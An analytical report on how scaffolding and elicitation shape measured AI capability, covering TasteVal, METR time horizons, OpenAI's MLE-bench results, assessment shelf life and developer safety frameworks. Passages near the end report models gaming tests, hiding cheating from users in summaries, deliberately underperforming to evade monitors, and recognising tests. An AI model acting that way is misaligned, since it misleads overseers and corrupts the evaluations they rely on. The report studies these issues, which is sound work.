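TasteVal splits the work between two agents. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words but can't write or run the code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, carries out each experiment and reports back. TasteVal has eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each run has up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026, with six runs per task, and recruited 24 human experts to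 direct the same Coder.

Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

The score used is the worse run's final score. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over runs and tasks, using the best expert on each task. When a model is far from the experts' level, they first compare it with a closer model and then convert the result.

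The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0) after that. The Coder was the same throughout, so better coding by the newer models can't explain the rise.

The quality of the final result grew much more slowly. Measured against the expert's final score, it doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because improvement slows late in a run, so a model that does only slightly better than an expert can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. MLE-bench's medal rate is closer to the measure of final quality, since it depends on the final submission and not on how soon the agent found it.

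TasteVal's scaffold varied slightly between models. Most worked in a ReAct loop, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o had a simpler set of actions. Older models also had help that didn't exist when they were released, such as the 2026 agent that wrote the code for GPT-4's experiments. The trend therefore compares what the models can do with today's tools, which is the right comparison for isolating the effect of the model but doesn't show what anyone could have measured at release.

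Jaffe and Sherburn also changed the scaffold in two ways while keeping the model fixed.

- **One agent instead of two:** Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as a Researcher with a separate Coder, and 0.80 when it did everything itself in Claude Code. The ratio between them is 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67.
- **Forced thinking:** A modified scaffold kept Claude Opus 5.0 from sitting idle during an experiment until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as efficient, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, and raised the total cost by 53%.

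At one doubling every three months, a factor f equals 3 × log₂(f) months of progress, so the forced-thinking scaffold's effect equals about 1.4 months. The interval for the first comparison includes differences of up to roughly two months in either direction, so neither result proves or rules out a modest scaffold effect.

Forced thinking keeps Opus 5.0 working when it would otherwise stop, roughly as AIDE did for GPT-4o. In the transcripts, the model more often predicted an experiment's result and listed reasons to abandon the experiment. With forced thinking, Opus 5.0's score was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of the newer Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.0 cost 42% more to run. Similarly, the Baidu agent did better with Gemini-2.5-Pro than other teams' agents did with its successor, but the Opus result is on a smaller scale and much less certain.

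The gap between models was far larger. On four of the tasks, the multiplier was 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.12 for Opus 5.0, a factor of eight. But Jaffe and Sherburn did only limited elicitation and expect that better scaffolds could raise scores substantially. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so there is room to spend much more on each run. Because Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, no outside team can spend six months building an agent for them, as happened with MLE-bench. Secrecy protects TasteVal from leaked answers but also prevents most of the post-release rise in scores that a public benchmark would show.

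Jaffe and Sherburn also ran the same four tasks with the scoring function and validation data hidden, so the models had to find their own way to measure progress. The multiplier fell by more than half for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Most of the scaffolds that did well on MLE-bench rely on a provided score to guide their search, so their gains may transfer less well to tasks without one.

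### How constant is METR's scaffold?

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to track models over several years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

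P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025. METR has changed both the tasks and the software that runs them, so the trend can't be attributed to the models alone.

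The largest documented change came in January 2026, when METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its time horizon estimates. METR added tasks, switched to the Inspect evaluation system, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. As a result, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

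None of these models had changed. At 89 days per doubling, GPT-5's 55% rise equals about 56 days of progress along the trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would make the rise a correction to the measurement rather than a gain from elicitation. But METR changed the tasks and the software together, and the revised estimates alone don't separate their effects.

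METR also left some older models out of the new version because the scaffold they needed for using tools would have required large changes. Jaffe and Sherburn had the same problem with GPT-4 and gave it a simpler scaffold instead. A scaffold that is fair to every model from 2023 to 2026 may not exist. Using one that suits recent models for all of them would exaggerate the model effect, because early models fail in it, while using one simple enough for GPT-4 would hide part of the effect, because recent models couldn't show their full ability.

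METR doesn't assume that scaffolds have no effect, and its *February 2026 progress report* mentions research on how they affect time horizons. Its trend still comes much closer than the MLE-bench record to isolating the effect of the model, because one organisation chooses the scaffolds and isn't competing for first place. TasteVal, which uses different tasks and a fixed Coder, gives a similar recent doubling time (3.0 months against METR's 3.6). This is only loose support, since TasteVal measures computing time saved and METR measures the length of tasks.

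Both trends mostly describe work with a clear measure of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

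## What developers measured before release

Developers testing a model before release also have to choose a scaffold, and a poor choice can make the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI is a useful case because it built MLE-bench and has used it in its own assessments. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its new models.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates each model on biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes High self-improvement capability as equivalent to that of a high-performing mid-career research engineer. No benchmark measures that directly, so OpenAI runs several tests and makes a judgment from the results.

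OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High for self-improvement (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Its first model to reach High was GPT-6.2 Astra, 15 months later in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Cybersecurity ratings rose sooner. OpenAI had already rated the GPT-5.6 models High in that area (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026) and GPT-6 Astra Critical (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
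|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | High | below High | below High |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High | below High |
| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, updated | High | High | below High |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical | below High |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | below High |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

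The August row lists another model that its developer updated without renaming. That month, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in Codex.

### GPT-5 before and after release

OpenAI ran six self-improvement tests on GPT-5. Three, including SWE-bench Verified, covered software engineering. The other three were closer to research: MLE-bench, ten of the papers from PaperBench, and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, in which a model has to diagnose 20 real problems that each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve.

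OpenAI tested agents on a 30-competition subset of MLE-bench. Agents had a GPU and 24 hours per competition, or up to 100 hours in some experiments. ChatGPT agent, a product that predates GPT-5, had the highest score, with medals in 9% of the competitions. GPT-5 therefore won medals in at most 9%, or fewer than three of the 30.

Fifty days after GPT-5's release, Microsoft's R&D-Agent won medals with it in 35.1% of runs on the full benchmark, with only 12 hours per competition. The full benchmark has a larger share of easy competitions than OpenAI's subset, but the published rates allow a rough correction:

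1. A rate of 35.1% is about 26.3 medals per pass through the 75 competitions. R&D-Agent's 68.2% on MLE-bench Lite accounts for 15.0 of them.
2. The other 11.3 medals came from the 53 Medium and High competitions, a rate of 21.4%.
3. The subset has 5 Low competitions and 25 harder ones. At the same rates, R&D-Agent would win 5 × 0.682 + 25 × 0.214 = 8.8 medals there, or about 29%.

The same method gives about 13% for AIDE with o1-preview, the best agent of 2024.

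| | OpenAI's test of GPT-5 | R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | AIDE with o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Aug 2025 | Sep 2025 | Oct 2024 |
| Run by | OpenAI | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Hours per competition | 24, sometimes up to 100 | 12 | 24 |
| Medal rate, all 75 | – | 35.1% | 16.9% |
| Medal rate, subset of 30 | 9% or less | about 29% (estimate) | about 13% (estimate) |

OpenAI's medal rate was probably at most a third of what an outside team got from the same model in half the time. It was probably also lower than the rate OpenAI's own researchers had achieved ten months earlier with a much weaker model.

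The estimates assume that the 30 competitions are about as hard as the others in their tiers. They may be somewhat harder, because OpenAI chose them partly for being interesting and diverse. But to score only 9% on the subset, R&D-Agent would have to have won fewer than three of its 26 medals there, even though the subset contains 40% of the competitions. The subset also doesn't look unusually hard for later agents. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, CobraAgent won medals in 79% of runs on the subset using one GPU, while MLEvolve won medals in 65% of runs on the full benchmark.

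The scaffold is a more likely cause of the low score than the model's settings. OpenAI ran GPT-5 at its maximum verbosity, a higher setting than customers could choose. It describes giving the agent a virtual environment, a GPU, the data and instructions, but doesn't describe a search program like AIDE. If GPT-5 could decide when to stop, it may have submitted early, as GPT-4o did in OpenHands. On MLE-bench Lite, o1-preview's score fell even more when it ran without AIDE.

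A better MLE-bench score probably wouldn't have changed GPT-5's rating. OpenAI justified the rating by saying of all six tests together that GPT-5 had improved modestly but did not meet the High thresholds. GPT-5 scored 2% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the best result of any model. An agent that wins medals in 29% of Kaggle competitions is also still far less capable than a good mid-career research engineer.

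The other evidence also had flaws. When OpenAI stopped using OpenAI-Proof Q&A in July 2026, it explained that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. At least two of the six tests therefore made GPT-5 look weaker than it was, one because of poor elicitation and one because of faulty questions. Several low scores are weaker evidence than they appear when each is too low for a different reason.

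### The tests that replaced MLE-bench

OpenAI kept the 30-competition subset for some time after GPT-5. In its card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI lists it with three of the other tests it had used for GPT-5: PaperBench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, and a test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI's engineers. With GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the company switched to a new set of five tests, because newer models could attempt more realistic work and the old tests were wearing out:

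- **Research debugging:** The model looks for the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix.
- **KernelGen 1P:** The model writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- **NanoGPT:** The model speeds up the training of a small language model on one H100. The score is the fraction of training time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which would cut an hour of training to about 17 minutes.
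- **PostTrainBench Lite:** The model has five hours and one H100 to improve a small open-weight model on a given benchmark, such as a set of maths problems.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** The model works on 72 machine learning problems. OpenAI kept the most informative competitions from the original and replaced the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026, such as the Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge.

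The newer problems should reduce the chance that a model has memorized a winning solution. But MLE-Bench Revised also changes the rules, which makes its scores hard to compare with anyone else's. Agents can submit up to three times, see their test score each time, and then improve their solution. The public leaderboard disqualified Disarray over feedback from the test set. Human entrants on Kaggle also get scores during a contest, but from a separate part of the test data, so a solution tuned to those scores can still do badly in the final ranking.

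To score models, OpenAI first generates a set of strong solutions to each problem with a scaffold that uses extra computing power. It then runs models without that scaffold and reports their solutions' percentile rank among the strong ones rather than among human entries.

This score is evidence about the scaffold effect, but OpenAI doesn't say which model wrote the reference solutions. If the new model wrote them, a low score would mean that elicitation adds a lot to what it can do. If an older model wrote them, a high score would mean that the new model has caught up with a well-elicited predecessor. Either way, the score doesn't measure how the new model with the best available scaffold compares with people, which is closer to what the High threshold is about.

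OpenAI considers the revised test closer to saturation than the original, but more informative. Outside teams have kept reporting scores on the original 75 competitions or on Lite, so their results can no longer be compared with OpenAI's, as they could for GPT-5. For instance, Du and colleagues scored 77.3% on Lite with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's card for that model has no comparable score.

MLE-Bench Revised seems to have had little weight in the 2026 ratings. For GPT-6 Astra, the clearest evidence was the debugging test. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of 41 bugs and was below its indicative threshold for High. OpenAI also qualifies several other results. For example, it says that good performance on NanoGPT doesn't demonstrate that a model could design and run the training of a frontier model.

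The debugging result could be sensitive to the scaffold, since each of the 41 bugs counts for 2.4 points. If the threshold were 80%, one more bug would be enough to reach it. The threshold may well be higher, but in other tests changing the scaffold has moved scores by far more than 2.4 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess that threshold from tests that are only informational. This improves on the GPT-5 card, where a reader can't tell which of the six results mattered most.

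### Lower bounds and upper bounds

In the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it tried various elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant. It calls its results "a lower bound" on what the models can do. More prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could produce behavior beyond what OpenAI or its outside testers saw.

That warning is accurate, but a lower bound can only show that a model has reached a threshold. Showing that a model is below one requires an upper bound. A rating of "below High" is therefore justified only if the gap between the model's score and the threshold is larger than any gain that better elicitation could produce. For GPT-5 on MLE-bench, elicitation added about 20 points within two months.

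OpenAI does calculate something like an upper bound in biology. Its models refuse some questions, which lowers their scores even when they may know the answers. OpenAI therefore also reports what each score would be if every refusal counted as a success. On one set of questions about laboratory know-how, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, above the 80% threshold. For some of the more advanced biology tests, OpenAI also used a version of the model without the usual tendency to refuse.

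A weak scaffold is harder to correct for than refusals, because transcripts show when a model refused but not what solution it would have found with a better scaffold. But OpenAI could report how much its best scaffold adds to each self-improvement test, and MLE-Bench Revised suggests that OpenAI already has a suitable scaffold.

OpenAI has put more visible effort into elicitation in cybersecurity. It ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, to test whether the model could attack well-protected software. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a browser build that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Staff supervised the runs for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. These runs helped OpenAI conclude that Astra had reached Critical.

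The self-improvement tests seem to have involved less elicitation by comparison, though OpenAI may have done more than it describes. PostTrainBench Lite allows half as much time as the original PostTrainBench, and OpenAI caps its score at the level of the small model's official fine-tuned version. A company trying to speed up its own research would probably use 64 subagents, as an attacker would, so if that much elicitation is justified in one case, it is justified in both.

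On PostTrainBench Lite, models at higher reasoning settings sometimes tuned their work too narrowly to the evaluation and did worse than at lower settings. The GPT-5.6 card's results at several levels of reasoning effort are therefore more useful than the single score that earlier cards mostly gave.

A developer can also get a higher score from its model than an outside tester does. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark. According to the software company MindStudio, Astra got that score in a scaffold tuned for it, and scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold that the benchmark's organisers use for every model. MindStudio attributes the whole gap to how the scaffolds handle memory. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for the cause, but a 37-point gap would be larger than GPT-5's gap on MLE-bench.

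The outside score was higher than the developer's for GPT-5 but lower for Astra. This fits the incentives, since a high puzzle score helps to sell a model, while a high self-improvement score brings extra obligations. It doesn't prove that OpenAI held back on the safety tests. The company rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, although lower ratings would have been more convenient. A simpler explanation is that developers spend more engineering time on launch results than on one of several tests in a safety assessment.

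Scores for a released model can also change between a developer's own cards. Irregular, a security company, tests OpenAI's models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real products. In the July 2026 card, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%). In the September card, where it served as the comparison for GPT-6 Astra, it solved 34 of 226 (15.0%). The set of challenges changed between the two cards, so better elicitation may not account for the whole increase.

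### METR's assessments for OpenAI

OpenAI also gives outside evaluators access before release. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes (95% interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. A tenfold speedup is a far more demanding standard than OpenAI's High threshold.

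METR explicitly allowed for some error. According to OpenAI's summary, it expected its conclusions to hold even after a further improvement about as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR measured that improvement at 50%, slightly less than the 55% it later added to its estimate for GPT-5 in its January 2026 revision. The revision doesn't overturn the conclusion, because a model with a time horizon of three and a half hours is still far from a tenfold speed-up, but it suggests that a margin of one model generation is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement.

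METR's confidence also depended on the assumption that its results were consistent with what OpenAI's researchers knew. OpenAI supported this assumption by telling METR that it knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. This assurance was about METR's software tasks and would have been wrong for MLE-bench, because OpenAI's own leaderboard had shown large differences between scaffolds since 2024.

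METR expected more capable models to need much more rigorous testing than this, perhaps with fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities. It also pointed out that some of the risks it was assessing come from a developer's internal use of a model or from theft of its weights. If METR had found a serious risk of that kind, the best time to act would have passed before it got access.

METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated unusually often, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. METR instead relied on other test results and OpenAI's incident reports, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI suggests that the cheating may come from training the model to be persistent. Persistence, which scaffolds such as AIDE supplied to earlier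 models, raises scores on long research tasks but may also make those scores harder to trust.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built ImpossibleMLEBench to test whether models cheat. AISI gives a model machine learning tasks and tells it to aim for impossibly good scores. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. In its private reasoning, it often described its strategy as cheating, then played this down or left it out when it summarised its work for the user.

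A model could also score too low on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy didn't drop. But when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this without being pushed. Mowshowitz worries about the trend because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. A better scaffold can correct for a model giving up early, but it may not correct for deliberate underperformance.

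## How long a pre-release assessment stays valid

A developer that rates a model below a danger threshold needs the rating to hold for as long as people can use the model. If outside teams keep raising the model's score, a rating that was right at release can become wrong without any change to the model. The time until that happens is the assessment's shelf life, and the simplest estimate of it is

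shelf life = (threshold − measured score) / growth per month

No developer has set a danger threshold on MLE-bench, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the threshold is a medal rate of 60% and the developer measures 43.6% before release, leaving a margin of 16.4 points. The table shows that margin divided by the unrounded growth rate of each model whose score outside teams raised.

| Growth rate taken from | Points per month | Shelf life in months |
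|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, first 29 days | 11 | 1.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, to spring | 4.0 at most | 4.1 or more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| o1-preview | 0.7 | 22 |
| o3 | 0 | no limit |

The same assessment could expire in six weeks or last for years. Much of the difference comes from how hard people worked to improve each model's scores after release. To estimate how long an assessment will stay valid, a developer would therefore have to predict how much interest its model will attract, as well as how much further its scores can rise.

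Part of the range also comes from measuring growth in points. If growth is measured in log-odds, the shelf life is still 2.6 months at Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate, but falls to 5.9 months at DeepSeek-R1's and 14 months at o1-preview's. The longest of these three estimates is then about five times the shortest, rather than eight times.

### What the formula leaves out

Scores rise unevenly. On 25 November 2025, the best score with Gemini-2.5-Pro was 44.0%, up 0.4 points in six weeks. Applying the formula that day, with the same 60% threshold, would have given a shelf life of more than four years. Thirty-two days later, Baidu scored 59.6%. The 2.6 months in the table closely matches that episode because the invented case starts at Baidu's first score.

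The formula also assumes that the developer measured the model's ability correctly at the start. A five-point error in the score changes the shelf life by less than a month at Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate, but by almost seven months at o1-preview's. Poor elicitation can cause a much larger error. OpenAI's MLE-bench score for GPT-5 was probably about 20 points below what Microsoft's R&D-Agent reached within two months. If the developer in the invented case had underestimated the score by 20 points, the model's real score at release would have been 63.6%, already over the threshold, and the assessment would have had no shelf life.

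It is hard to say how much of a gap like GPT-5's is growth and how much is measurement error. Microsoft had published an earlier version of R&D-Agent three months before GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI could have measured at least some of those 20 points itself.

### Leaving a safety margin

One remedy is to act before the measured score reaches the threshold. METR (2024) suggested a margin of this kind in its example evaluation protocol, to cover improvements by the developer before the next round of tests and improvements by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the model's weights. The margin has to be at least as large as the growth expected before the next test:

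| Time until the next test | At o1-preview's rate | At DeepSeek-R1's rate | At Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2 points | 7.5 points | 18.7 points |
| 6 months | 4.4 points | 14.9 points | 37.5 points |
| 12 months | 8.8 points | 29.9 points | 74.9 points |

With a threshold of 60% and a test every six months, a model improving at o1-preview's rate could score up to 55.6% and still pass. At Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate, the limit would be 22.5%. If tests were yearly, no score could pass at that rate, because the margin for a year's growth would be larger than the threshold.

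The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, included a sixfold buffer in scaling. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the policy's change log that, a year into the policy, its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

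Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in 2025, sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous capability level. The threshold is meant to be triggered if a model might reach that level before the next tests. If progress made this safety buffer inadequate, the company could lower the threshold or test more often. The design is sensible, but the threshold depends on the same uncertain growth rate as the table above.

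A developer can avoid the calculation by assuming that a model has already crossed the threshold. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with AI laws, OpenAI reports that it has done this when it couldn't rule out a crossing, even without direct evidence of one. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar rule. Once the stricter safeguards are in place, it matters much less when the model's score crosses the threshold. However, developers may put expensive safeguards on models that don't need them, and they still have to consider the next threshold.

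### Eliciting more before release

Better testing before release raises the measured score, so less of the later rise comes as a surprise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already calls for evaluations that approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, using the highest-capability settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". This standard was in force when OpenAI tested GPT-5, but the model's low MLE-bench score suggests that OpenAI didn't meet it on that test, since the AIDE and R&D-Agent scaffolds were both public.

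According to its change log, Anthropic found that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have missed much. It also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its staff used the time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush.

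Testing less often but more carefully is sometimes worthwhile. At DeepSeek-R1's growth rate, adding three months between tests requires 7.5 more points of margin, so the longer interval is worthwhile only if more careful testing reveals at least 7.5 points that a quicker test would miss. At Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate, it would have to reveal almost 19.

Elicitation can't reveal gains from methods that nobody has invented yet. When Google released Gemini-2.5-Pro in March 2025, the strongest scaffolds of December 2025 did not exist. A developer with a large budget might have built something comparable, but several capable teams worked on the same model that autumn and only one got far past 44%. Strong elicitation therefore protects a developer better against errors like GPT-5's than against jumps like Baidu's.

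### Forecasting later gains

Forecasting requires a way to compare improvements as different as a better prompt, a new tool and further training. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed expressing each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same benefit.

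Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and a new scaffold raises this to 50%. If a model trained with five times as much compute would score 50% without the scaffold, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues found that some improvements had compute-equivalent gains of 5 to 20 and cost less than 1% as much as training the model.

Gains of that size would be large compared with the limits in Anthropic's older policies. A single improvement worth a factor of five would use up most of a sixfold buffer. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute also converts performance improvements into training compute, but Anthropic counted scaffolds and prompts separately, by elapsed time, because it had no metric for their effect.

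Nobody has published compute-equivalent gains for the MLE-bench scaffolds. Calculating them would require testing a series of models that differ only in training compute, all in the same scaffold. Google's tests allow a cruder comparison. Replacing AIDE with MARS raised scores about twice as much as moving AIDE to the next Gemini model.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to extend the 2023 work to make predictions. They described the result as incomplete and involving a good deal of guesswork, and published it mainly to get feedback before running experiments.

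METR's early experiments suggested that a modest effort by outsiders adds little to a model's performance after release. In 2024 METR built a series of agents on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and tested them on a mixed set of moderately easy tasks. It wanted to compare what outsiders could add with the gains from OpenAI's own training after the initial release. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, OpenAI's further training raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while METR's changes to prompts and tools produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. METR concluded that it may be hard to increase a model's dangerous capabilities dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it competently, but called for more research.

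This conclusion doesn't hold everywhere. In later MLE-bench results, Baidu gained 16 points with Gemini-2.5-Pro. A null result from one team's modest effort doesn't rule out gains by a dozen competing teams. Gains also depend on the task, because a scaffold has hundreds of chances to improve a solution in a day-long Kaggle competition but few in a short, easy task. METR revisited the question in 2026 by measuring time horizons with Claude Code and Codex.

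Anthropic's 2025 policy required informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve before the next tests, and how the model would then score. Anthropic called both open research questions. The record on MLE-bench gives little reason to think anyone could have made these forecasts accurately. A forecaster in October 2025 had two earlier growth rates, 0.7 and 2.5 points a month. The next rate was 6.2 points a month.

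### Testing again

Re-testing doesn't require a forecast, but it shows that a model has crossed the threshold only after it has happened. In the invented case, tests every six months would catch the crossing 3.4 months late at Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate of growth. At DeepSeek-R1's slower rate, the delay would be 5.4 months. The model would score 58.5% at month 6, just under the threshold, and cross it at 6.6 months, but the developer wouldn't find out until the test at month 12. Tests every three months would shorten the delays to 0.4 and 2.4 months.

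A retesting schedule works only if the tester uses the new scaffold, because running the original one again would give the same score, apart from noise. Baidu and many other teams submitted their scores without code, so a developer would have to ask them for access to it or accept the scores as evidence.

Alternatively, a developer could commit to a new assessment after a specific event, such as an outside team beating the pre-release score by more than five points. This would take the developer little effort, because other people do most of the work. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, this rule would not have required a new assessment in November. It would have required one on 27 December, when the score was already within half a point of 60%. The rule therefore also needs a margin large enough to allow for one big jump in the score.

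Triggers also work only if teams have somewhere to report scores. The MLE-bench leaderboard is paused, so a safety team would have to look for scores in papers, and even the developers of competing agents have missed results that way.

### What the current rules require

Most rules on updating an assessment concern changes the developer makes. The main company frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1). Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier models.

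| Text | What leads to a new assessment or report | Would a better outside scaffold count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | a new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | not automatically |
| Anthropic's policy | a report on all public models every 3–6 months, plus extra analyses for much more capable or riskier models | only in the next regular report |
| Google DeepMind's framework | a model's first external deployment, then meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance | unclear |
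| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | reasonable grounds to think the case for acceptable risk is materially undermined, plus a six-monthly check | yes, if the gain is large enough |
| SB 53 | release of a new or substantially modified model | probably not |
| RAISE Act | similar to SB 53 | probably not |

OpenAI's framework comes closest to describing the problem. Like OpenAI's system cards, it treats elicitation results as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving. OpenAI also promises to monitor new elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but the framework sets no deadline for reassessment and no size of gain that would require it.

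OpenAI's examples of deployments that need an assessment include new frontier models, much more capable agents (even if only OpenAI's staff use them), updates with unexpectedly large gains, and changes such as releasing a model's weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it. If OpenAI adopted an outside team's scaffold for its own research, that could count as a new agent. If the team only published a higher score, OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether to act.

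In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it would revise this framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the change as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for structured safety arguments during training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Those plans focus on models in development, where the risk from a released model's scaffolds hardly arises.

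Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, new and existing models were due for a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods (a footnote lists agent scaffolding as one) had accumulated. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that system with Risk Reports, which set out the evidence on each model's capabilities. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, a broader scope than most rules have. Extra analyses between reports are due only when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or finds that one it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

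A scaffold that appears just after one report's cutoff date could therefore go uncovered for up to about seven months, until the next report. At Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate, a score would rise 44 points in that time. No real model would sustain that rate, but it shows how slow the reporting cycle is compared with the fastest gains. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to repeat every capability test on older models with new scaffolds.

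Anthropic had another reason to move away from fixed thresholds. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. A developer that can't measure how far a model is below a threshold can't calculate how long its assessment will stay valid.

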